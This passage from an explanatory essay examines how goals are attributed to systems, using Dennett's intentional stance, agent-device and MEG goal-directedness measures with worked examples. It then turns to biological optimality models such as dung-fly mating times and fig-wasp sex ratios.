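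This is a serious objection to using compression as a test of what exists. It matters less when we are choosing between two descriptions of the same record, since that choice should depend on what is in the record. But the faulty cable shows that a system can have a goal that the test fails to detect.

### A lectern that wants to stay put

A goal description can also seem to compress the behavior of something that has no goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, which would explain why it doesn't move. He replies that this description gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

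The bare criterion doesn't exclude the lectern. A record of its position every second for an hour has 3,600 identical entries, and the story about the center of the civilized world is much shorter than that record. But "it doesn't move" is shorter still and predicts just as well. A goal description therefore has to beat both the bit map and the best description that doesn't mention goals. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, likewise argues that critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of the bare definition, which wasn't meant to rule out such cases by itself.

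Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offered a stricter rule, the "unity condition". We may explain behavior by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That sentence already covers everything it does, so "it wants food" adds nothing. Now suppose another animal responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements. Its situations are alike only in that it can do something to get food (or that they closely resemble situations where it can), and its movements only in that they tend to get it. Without the idea of getting food, we would have to list each kind of situation and the movement that follows.

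The lectern clearly fails this condition. According to Bennett, a thermostat fails too, because one simple rule connects the temperature to the switch. Dennett was willing to call the thermostat a very simple believer, and saw only a difference of degree between it and us. Bennett agreed that talk of goals can be more or less justified, but added that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". A strong chess engine is well above the bottom, because its good moves share no pattern on the board that we could describe without mentioning winning.

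### A predictor that needs no goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different problem. Suppose Martians with superhuman intelligence could predict everything we do from physics alone, much as we can predict a thermostat. They would never need to mention what we want, so goals might seem to be only an aid for observers who can't do the physics.

Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they might not see that countless other finger movements, or another broker altogether, could have placed the same order with almost the same effect on the market.

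He also imagined a contest between the Martian and a person on Earth who overhears Mrs. Gardner on the phone with someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. The person predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. The Martian would find the person's prediction almost magical.

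Nozick's Martians could repeat their calculations with different finger movements and find that the market hardly changes. But to summarize that finding, they would need a category such as "ways of ordering 500 shares", which groups movements by their purpose. They would therefore use the goal to identify which changes make no difference, even though it would not improve their forecasts.

How useful a goal description is depends on who is predicting. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system counts as an agent only relative to a frame of reference, and suggests that one could develop Dennett's idea into a rule for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain. Dennett held that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

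### Why the pattern should hold next time

A goal description that compresses everything a system has done may still mispredict what it does next. For the faulty adding machine described earlier, "it adds one" fits every input the engineer tested and is shorter than the correct description, so anyone who picked the shorter description would pick the wrong one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an online essay about Dennett. Many arguments about the danger of AI rely on the prediction that a system pursuing the wrong goal will do something catastrophic in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah asked why we should expect such predictions to be reliable in those circumstances if "has a goal" only means that we can reliably predict the system's behavior by taking the intentional stance.

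In reply, jbkjr suggested that we could require a goal description to predict behavior in new situations as well as old ones. But he accepted that we would need further assumptions, for instance about how the system works inside, to explain why any description should meet that requirement. Shah agreed. Ladyman and Ross include a similar requirement in their definition of a real pattern, which must support predictions about cases not yet observed. This requirement improves the definition, but we can't know in advance from the requirement alone which patterns will meet it. For AI models, researchers have to find out by testing them in new conditions.

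Dennett explained why goal descriptions keep working. *Real Patterns* describes regularities that survive because selection favors them. They are not laws of physics, and the system doesn't have to contain them as rules. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Similarly, evolution has shaped people to believe roughly what they ought to believe, given what they have seen, and to want roughly what is good for them. This gives us a reason to expect the pattern to continue, because the process that produced the behavior favored the result we are using to predict it, whereas no such process lies behind the lectern's imaginary desire.

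Selection gives us reason to trust a goal description only to the extent that new conditions match those in which selection took place. Dennett's example was an alarm clock. We can predict when it will ring by looking at its face, but if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. Much less obvious changes can also make the prediction fail. KataGo's training selected it for winning, but it still lost to ring attacks that its practice games had not prepared it for. Selection also doesn't explain how the system achieves its results. Dennett called the evolutionary explanation of human rationality true but "strikingly uninformative" on that question.

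Dennett also thought that we can't say what an animal believes or wants without relying on facts about what evolution designed it to do. Bennett disagreed, noting that people explained behavior by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thought that what we can say depends on how the animal behaves, and would behave, in different environments. This suggests that we can test a goal without knowing the system's history by varying the conditions. If a fox chases a rabbit along the same path a hundred times, it may be following the path. If someone blocks the path and the fox goes around, wanting the rabbit becomes the better explanation, though we still have to guess how the fox will respond to something it has never met, such as an electric fence.

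## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A compression test shows which of two descriptions is better. A number would show how much better, but there is no standard way to calculate one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that the field still lacks an established method for reliably attributing goals. Two proposals, however, are simple enough to work through on small examples. One compares a goal description with a description that mentions no goal, and the other compares it with random guessing.

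### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal, and the outputs are derived by finding which ones would achieve it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that proposed AlphaGo's moves is better described as an agent, because its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its two descriptions are about equally simple.

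To turn this into a number, Orseau and colleagues treat each kind of description as a large family of possible systems and calculate how probable each family makes the observed behavior. Call these probabilities M_agent and M_device. If we start out thinking that the two families are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device family, the next move depends only on the previous move and what is in the square ahead. Four possible previous moves and six possible things ahead make 24 situations, and so 4^24 (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible rule tables. In the agent family, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons, knows the map and takes the best route, except for mistakes at some unknown rate.

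| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction. They are also message lengths, like the bit counts for Dennett's dots, but in units of about 1.44 bits. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the scores differ by 6.85 units, which makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The method also classified the triangle that took a roundabout route as an agent, because a simple rule table would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

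In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. Treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this badly, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 for treating it as a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent's score fell to 30.3. Each change of goal adds to the score, just as each added desire lengthens a goal description.

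The formula gives a 92 percent probability that the random triangle is a device, but this only means that the device family described it less badly than the other family did. Neither describes it well, since giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would give a loss of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than either family's.

The answer also depends on what we put in each family. If the device family contains every possible computer program, some of those programs will plan routes to goals, so describing an agent as a device will add at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. Penalizing slow programs avoids this, but then everything may look like an agent, because the time the agent family spends planning isn't penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call the result a subjective probability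 because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

Some restriction on goals is unavoidable. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behavior, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behavior. For example, we can always suppose the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. The triangle running in circles then counts as a perfect agent. They describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognize agents by a special feature of their behavior, and cite the agent and device test as an approach that has to overcome it. In the grid experiment, the test succeeds because it allows only four goals, none of which is running in circles. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework can't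 show which of the many possible goals is better to attribute to a system.

### A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which does not require specifying a family of devices. Under MEG, a system is goal-directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by assuming that it pursues that goal with some level of skill.

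To use this definition, we have to predict how an imperfect pursuer of the goal would act. Entropy is the uncertainty in a probability distribution, which we have been measuring in bits. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. In step-by-step decision problems, these policies differ only in a number β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the system acts at random, at high values it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative values it favors bad ones. The score is

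MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here p_β is the predicted probability of the action the system took, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum is over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behavior.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can tell which end, and it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The predicted probability of going toward the cheese is

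e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The prediction is best when this probability equals 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the predicted probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

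A mouse that is right 80 percent of the time therefore scores 0.28 bits out of a maximum of 1. This is the same number of bits per dot that the words "bar code" would save at 20 percent noise.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding it that often is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Scaling the rewards up or down doesn't change the score. If the cheese were worth +2 and missing it −2, the best β would be half as large. The score does add up over decisions, however. Ten two-way choices allow a maximum of 6.9, so a score of 2, which is impossible in the corridor, would be unimpressive in a longer task.

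### Why an easier goal gives a lower score

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. At each step there is a 30 percent chance that wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

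In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each version. They scored each policy in two ways, first against the true goal and then against whichever goal a neural network could find that predicted the policy best. (Finding an unknown objective is a problem in its own right.)

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
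|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, yet the score for the true goal fell by more than half as the goal grew, apart from a small rise at the end. When many policies reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal of reaching those squares predicts its path more precisely than a goal of reaching any of the four, although the reward covered all four. The score for the best goal found could be below 37.8 in the first row because the network can miss the best goal.

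In the other experiment, the agent picked a wrong or random move some fraction of the time. The score for the true goal was 2.4 when this fraction was 10 percent, 0.2 at 50 percent and close to zero beyond that. The fall toward zero is expected, but 2.4 is surprisingly low given that a perfect policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG assumes that serious mistakes are rare and minor ones common, whereas an agent that makes mistakes at random is as likely to step toward the cliff as to waste a move somewhere safe. The agent family in the balloon experiment assumes that all mistakes are equally likely, which would suit this agent better. Allowing other goals raised this agent's MEG score to 26.1. A low score can therefore mean that we have assumed the wrong kind of mistakes, even if we have the right goal.

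### What the score depends on

The evaluator has to choose which outcomes the goal can refer to, and a bad choice can make the score worthless. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For example, a mouse that always turns left gets the maximum for the goal of turning left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over things other than actions, such as the agent's position on the grid, and mention that penalizing complicated goals could also work.

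We may also leave out the outcome that matters. If the mouse is looking for warmth and we record only whether it gets cheese, it may score near zero however determined it is. The score can also change if we record how much cheese the mouse ate instead of just whether it got any. A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. A mouse that can't smell will miss the cheese half the time, and Arghal and colleagues list mistaking inability for indifference among the main weaknesses of judging goals by behavior.

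The score applies only to the conditions in which we observed the system. If the cheese always sits on a yellow dish, the mouse scores equally well for seeking cheese and for seeking yellow dishes. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the grid.

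One remedy is to change the conditions deliberately and see whether the system adapts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) bases its definition of an agent on this idea, but its method gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, and someone must first label certain variables as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues show that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only when those labels are included, although both versions describe essentially the same mouse. They suggest calculating MEG under altered conditions, but leave this for future work.

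### Whether there is an objective fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Much of their argument consists of variations on an example about a mouse.

In one of them, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then behaves just like one moving at random. MEG is zero here because every policy does equally well, which leaves only the random prediction. The goal is so easy that success is no evidence at all, which is the extreme case of the CliffWorld result. Zero seems the right measure of how much we can learn from the behavior, but it doesn't show whether the mouse wants to reach the black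 hole.

A harder problem is how precisely to state the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that if the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. The score therefore can't show that cheese is only a means. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a distant goal without looking far into the future.

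Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which means guessing what the rival is guessing about it. The calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can have a definite value even if it is too hard to calculate.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's internal settings. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal leaves no unique signature, since many different settings can produce the same behavior. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the networks were very simple and a different way of reading them might have worked.

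The obvious reply to their main argument is that the intentional stance is only about how well a model fits, so a score based on it should measure fit. Fit is also objective once we have chosen the goal, the outcomes and the conditions, since everyone who then does the calculation for the mouse gets 0.19. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) summarize the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Their summary leaves out the objective half of Dennett's view, which concerns how well the stance works.

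Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply. They say that anyone who relies on Dennett has already given up objective measurement, because several interpretations of one system can be equally valid, and so shouldn't talk as if the score tracked a real underlying goal. They have a point about the wording of MacDermott and colleagues, who write that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". If goal-directedness is only predictive fit, it is unclear what could remain when the fit is poor. But we can make sense of the sentence without a hidden property. A mouse with a low score for seeking cheese might have a high score for seeking warmth, or for seeking cheese in another maze, and the low score is weak evidence about those other scores.

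On this reading, the dispute makes little difference in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures if people state the assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations, though they admit the results would matter only if the simulations resembled real use.

### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from goals to agents. It argues that each of four conditions for agency requires a choice by the observer. An agent needs a boundary, but when a person wields a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not, but in a causal model the answer depends on which variables we include. An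 agent must have a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as pursuing 20 degrees. Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if we look at its outputs, but not if we look at the rule itself, which stays the same.

The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which is too strong if we choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as the paper itself suggests. We can predict the broken thermostat perfectly from "It always sets 20 degrees", so attributing a goal to it adds nothing, just as with the lectern.

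A quantity can be real and still depend on a frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform. But physicists can convert one speed into the other, whereas *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves even an exact definition of a frame to later work. Without a conversion rule, we can safely compare two goal-directedness scores only if they use the same task, outcomes, conditions and assumptions about mistakes.

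## Building an optimality model with examples from biology

An optimality model derives the behavior that would best serve an objective, given the available options and constraints. A goal-directedness score, by contrast, measures how well a goal fits recorded behavior. Biologists use optimality models to predict, for example, how long a fly should mate or how many sons a wasp should have, and then compare the predictions with what the animals do.

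Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith set out the procedure in a 1990 review. The modeler poses a question, lists the options, chooses the quantity that the animal is assumed to maximize, and states the constraints. The modeler then calculates the best option, compares it with observations, and revises the model if they disagree. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2000), in *Adaptationism*, notes that Parker and Maynard Smith assumed from the start that their questions had adaptive answers, which invites the criticism that such models cannot fail. But their aim was to find out whether a biologist had understood the constraints under which the animal evolved, not to prove that animals are optimal.

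### Why dung flies mate for 36 minutes

One of the best-known examples is Parker's work on the yellow dung fly, which began in the 1960s. Males gather at fresh cow dung to seize females that come to lay eggs. A pair mates for about 36 minutes on average. The male then guards the female while she lays, and afterward looks for another.

Parker asked why mating in flies lasts 36 minutes. Asking why flies mate at all would have been too easy, since "to reproduce" is a good answer whether they take five minutes or two hours. The options were all possible mating times. Parker held the rest of the male's behavior fixed to keep the calculation simple.

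Choosing which quantity to maximize was harder, because natural selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants, and these are difficult to count. Rice (2012) explains in *Optimality Explanations* that modelers usually substitute something easier to measure. Parker used the number of eggs a male fertilizes per minute, averaged over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. Eggs per female would have been a poor choice because it ignores the other females a male could find if he stopped mating sooner. That model would predict matings of about 100 minutes, the time a male needs to fertilize all of a female's eggs.

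Parker measured the constraints experimentally. Females mate with several males, so he needed to know whose sperm fertilized the eggs. He irradiated some males so that their sperm could still fertilize eggs but the eggs would not develop. When an irradiated male mated first and a normal male second, about 80 percent of the eggs developed. In the reverse order, only about 20 percent did. The last male therefore fathers most of the offspring, so a male benefits from guarding his mate. Parker also interrupted matings at different times and found that the male's share of the eggs rises quickly at first and then levels off as mating continues. Searching and guarding took 156.5 minutes on average.

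### The marginal value theorem

The best time to stop follows from a result called the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976 for animals that feed in one patch after another. Let s be the time the male spends searching and guarding, and let g(t) be the share of the eggs he fertilizes by mating for t minutes. His average gain per minute over the whole cycle is

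R(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

The left side is the gain from one more minute of mating, and the right side is the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. A male should stay as long as the next minute would add more than this average, then leave.

We can see this with a simple curve, g(t) = 1 − e^(−0.0635t). We chose its steepness to put the optimum at 41 minutes, so the curve illustrates the rule but is not evidence for it. It also somewhat overstates the share of eggs that real males fertilize in 36 minutes.

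| Minutes of mating | Share of eggs fertilized | Gain from one more minute | Average gain per minute of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 1.78% | 0.407% |
| 36 | 90% | 0.65% | 0.467% |
| 41 | 93% | 0.47% | 0.469% |
| 60 | 98% | 0.14% | 0.452% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.01% | 0.389% |

Staying is worth more than four times the average at 20 minutes, but less than a third of the average by 60 minutes. The theorem also predicts shorter matings when females are easier to find. If searching and guarding took only 60 minutes, the average would be higher and the best mating time on this curve would fall to 30 minutes.

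Sober gives the optimal mating time for Parker's measured curve as 41 minutes, and *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020), a review of the research on this species, gives it as 42. Real matings are five or six minutes shorter.

### Explaining the remaining five minutes

On the illustrative curve, a male who stops at 36 minutes instead of 41 loses only about half a percent of his average gain. Selection for those last five minutes would be weak, so a small error in the model or in the flies' behavior could explain the difference.

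Two obvious corrections to the original model, including the effect of other males' mating times and accounting for virgin females, make little difference to its prediction. A male who mates with a virgin gains more quickly and should stop after about 11 minutes, but only about 3 percent of the females that arrive at the dung are virgins.

Later researchers learned more by asking how the best mating time differs between flies. Large males transfer sperm faster and spend less time finding and securing each female, so small males should mate for longer. They do, but the first model to include size predicted much longer matings for the smallest males than were observed. It assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs and pushed out a rival's. Tissue studies and isotope labeling showed that the sperm first enter a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's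 ducts carry them into storage. With this two-stage process included, the model's predictions came close to the observed times for males of all sizes. Learning about the mechanism corrected a constraint in the model, and the objective stayed the same.

The model also has to allow for differences between females. Larger females carry more eggs, and Simmons and colleagues report that a revised model matched both how long matings last and how steeply mating time rises with female size. When a male takes over a female who has already laid some eggs, the model correctly predicts a shorter mating but slightly exaggerates the effect of the number of eggs left.

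Adding detail to an optimality model doesn't always improve its predictions. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* describes a model that includes sperm reserves, the rate of meeting females and the time of day, and that assumes males maximize their success per day. The model predicts that larger males should mate for longer, but Simmons and colleagues report that larger males mate for less time.

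Sober objects that Parker treated the 156 minutes of searching and guarding as fixed before mating time evolved. If searching, guarding and mating times all evolved together, several combinations might be equally good, and selection would not explain why the flies ended up with this one, even if the model's prediction matched perfectly. Guarding, at least, has its own optimality explanation. A male who skipped it would save 16 minutes, but another male would probably seize the female before she finished laying.

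Rice adds that an accurate prediction is not enough for an explanation, because false assumptions can also lead to a correct number. We need separate evidence that the model describes the real trade-offs, and Parker's measurements provide some. But predicting that the best mating time will evolve also depends on idealizations, such as an infinite population and sons who copy their fathers' mating times exactly. For Sober, the close match is evidence that the kind of selection in the model was an important cause of mating time, but it doesn't establish that 36 minutes is optimal.

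### How many sons a mother should have

Unlike a dung fly's best mating time, a mother's best proportion of sons depends heavily on what others in the population do. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why many species produce males and females in about equal numbers. If sons are rare, each has more mates on average, so mothers who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. The same applies to daughters when they are rare. When sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the population settles at equal numbers of each. This is an equilibrium, where no mother gains by changing only her own proportion.

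Fisher's argument assumes that sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered species in which a few mothers lay their eggs in one place and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Brothers then compete with one another, which biologists call local mate competition. A mother gains little from a second son if he mostly takes matings from the first, whereas another daughter has offspring of her own and is another mate for the sons.

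Suppose n mothers each lay the same number of eggs in a patch. One mother makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, and the others make a fraction y. She has grandchildren through her daughters and through her sons' share of the matings with all the daughters in the patch. In units of one brood, her success is

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

At equilibrium, the slope of W with respect to x must be zero when x equals y. This gives (n − 1)(1 − x) = (n + 1)x, and so

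x = (n − 1) / 2n

The formula gives 4/10, or 40 percent sons, for five mothers and 25 percent for two. The proportion approaches Fisher's 50 percent as n grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which we should read as the smallest number of sons that can mate with all her daughters.

We can check the case of two mothers by counting. Suppose each lays 20 eggs, five of which are sons. There are 30 daughters in the patch, and each mother's sons mate with half of them, so each mother scores 15 daughters plus 15 matings, or 30. If one mother switches to ten sons while the other keeps five, her sons get two-thirds of the matings, but there are only 25 daughters, so her score falls to 10 + 16.7 = 26.7. If she switches to two sons instead, her score falls to 27.4. If both mothers started with ten sons, each would score only 20, and either could raise her score to 23.3 by switching to five.

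### Counting sons in wasp broods

Wasps are good for testing Hamilton's formula because a mother can control the sex of each egg. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized ones become sons. Some species, such as *Nasonia vitripennis*, also live much as the model assumes. This wasp lays its eggs on fly pupae. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes how the males, which cannot fly, stay near the pupa and compete for the emerging females. The females usually mate once, then fly off to find new hosts.

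Fig wasp mothers enter a fig to lay their eggs, and their offspring mate inside it. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical proportions of sons for different numbers of mothers (n). The table compares these proportions with Hamilton's formula and with a later version, (n − 1)(2n − 1) / n(4n − 1), which accounts for inbreeding. Inbreeding makes a wasp more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, so it favors slightly more daughters.

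| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Allowing for inbreeding | Typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | about 50% |

The 10 percent for lone mothers is only a small failure of the model, because sons have to mate with the females and help release them from the fig. The other rows are harder to explain, because the simpler formula fits them slightly better than the one with more realistic genetics. But the figures are rounded, typical values for many species, and exact predictions also depend on how much brood sizes vary, so the figures can't show which formula is better.

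The biologist Allen Herre compared 13 fig wasp species in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987). Sex ratios differed between broods with one mother and broods with two in the direction the theory predicted. Selection can refine a response only to conditions that animals encounter, and the sex ratios did tend to fit the theory more closely in the conditions that a species met most often.

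Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, regard a qualitative test as weak. They distinguish the claim that selection was an important cause of a trait from the stronger claim that the trait is optimal. A trend in the predicted direction can support the first claim, but the second requires individuals to match the predicted value. Suppose wasps in figs with two mothers average exactly 25 percent sons, as the model predicts. Every wasp might be producing 25 percent sons, or half might be producing none and the other half 50 percent, in which case no wasp matches the prediction.

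*Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp* (Greeff and Newman, 2010) compared two models of how a wasp adjusts the sex ratio of her offspring. One used only the size of her own clutch, and the other also used the size of another female's clutch. The second model explained the data 36 times better. Large clutches still contained too few sons, but this reduced reproductive success by only roughly 1 percent (a median selection coefficient of 0.01).

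A wasp may get close to the optimal sex ratio without counting her rivals. Fig wasps lay most of their sons early, and each lays fewer eggs when others share the fig. Suppose a wasp always lays ten sons first and then only daughters. Sons make up 10 percent of her eggs if she lays 100, 25 percent if competition stops her at 40, and 40 percent if it stops her at 25. Such a crude rule can also fail. In the fig wasp *Ceratosolen arabicus*, females of another species that lay in the same figs disrupt the sex ratio, and failing to adjust it properly reduces fitness.

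Reviewers generally consider these models a success. *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of mating in parasitoid wasps, says the theory has had enormous predictive success in this group. It adds that researchers still dispute whether and how vertebrates adjust the sex of their young. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* cites supporting evidence from organisms as different as fig wasps and malaria parasites. The fig wasp review *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* reports wide support for the predicted excess of daughters but calls some published examples unconvincing.

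### What to conclude when a prediction fails

A failed prediction doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. The modeler may have chosen the wrong quantity to maximize. Hamilton's formula counts a mother's own grandchildren, but when the other mothers are her sisters, their offspring carry many of her genes too. Researchers found that in some wasps of the family Bethylidae, the proportion of sons depends on whether the mothers sharing a host are sisters. The existing theory made no numerical prediction for this case, so Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, derived one that includes the effects on relatives. Their prediction agrees with the earlier results, but those results prompted the new model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about another species would be.

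The model may also leave out a constraint. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, found that *Nasonia* females with too little sperm produced too many sons. A female that runs out of sperm can lay only unfertilized eggs, which all become males. She cannot produce a brood of mostly daughters, however many more grandchildren that would give her.

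Finally, a trait may not be at its optimum even if the model has the right quantity and constraints. The population may not have had time to adapt to new conditions, or its genetics may prevent it from reaching the optimum. Sober's example is the human sickle-cell gene. People with two copies have severe anemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. People with one copy resist malaria without the anemia, which is the best combination where malaria is common. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of the children inherit exactly one copy. Selection therefore keeps both versions of the gene in the population and can't give everyone the best combination.

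These diagnoses lead to different tests. If sperm shortage is the cause, females with plenty of sperm should produce the predicted number of daughters. If kinship is the cause, sisters and strangers should behave differently under otherwise identical conditions. Some failures still have several possible explanations. In some species, mothers produce very few sons even when many mothers share a patch, although Hamilton's formula predicts that close to half the offspring will be male. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* examines two possibilities the formula leaves out: mothers may kill one another's young, and a dominant female may do most of the breeding.

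## Ruling out purposes invented after the fact

A biologist whose optimality model fails can propose a different purpose for the trait, and the new one may be right. But with enough revisions, a biologist can find a purpose that fits almost any trait, so the fit is only weak evidence that the purpose is correct. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that evolutionary biologists routinely replaced one failed adaptive explanation with another.

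### The church and the clam

The great dome of St. Mark's in Venice rests on round arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrow corner. The spaces exist because the builders put a dome on arches, and the artists made good use of them. The design suits the space so well that a visitor might think the builders made the space for the mosaic.

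Gould and Lewontin argue that biologists made the visitor's mistake when they divided an organism into traits and gave each one a purpose. The division itself can be wrong. A chin looks like a part of the body, but it results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw, so it may not be "for" anything. If a trait did its supposed job badly, biologists called it a compromise with the needs of other traits and still considered the organism well designed overall. Gould and Lewontin compare this reasoning to that of Dr. Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles.

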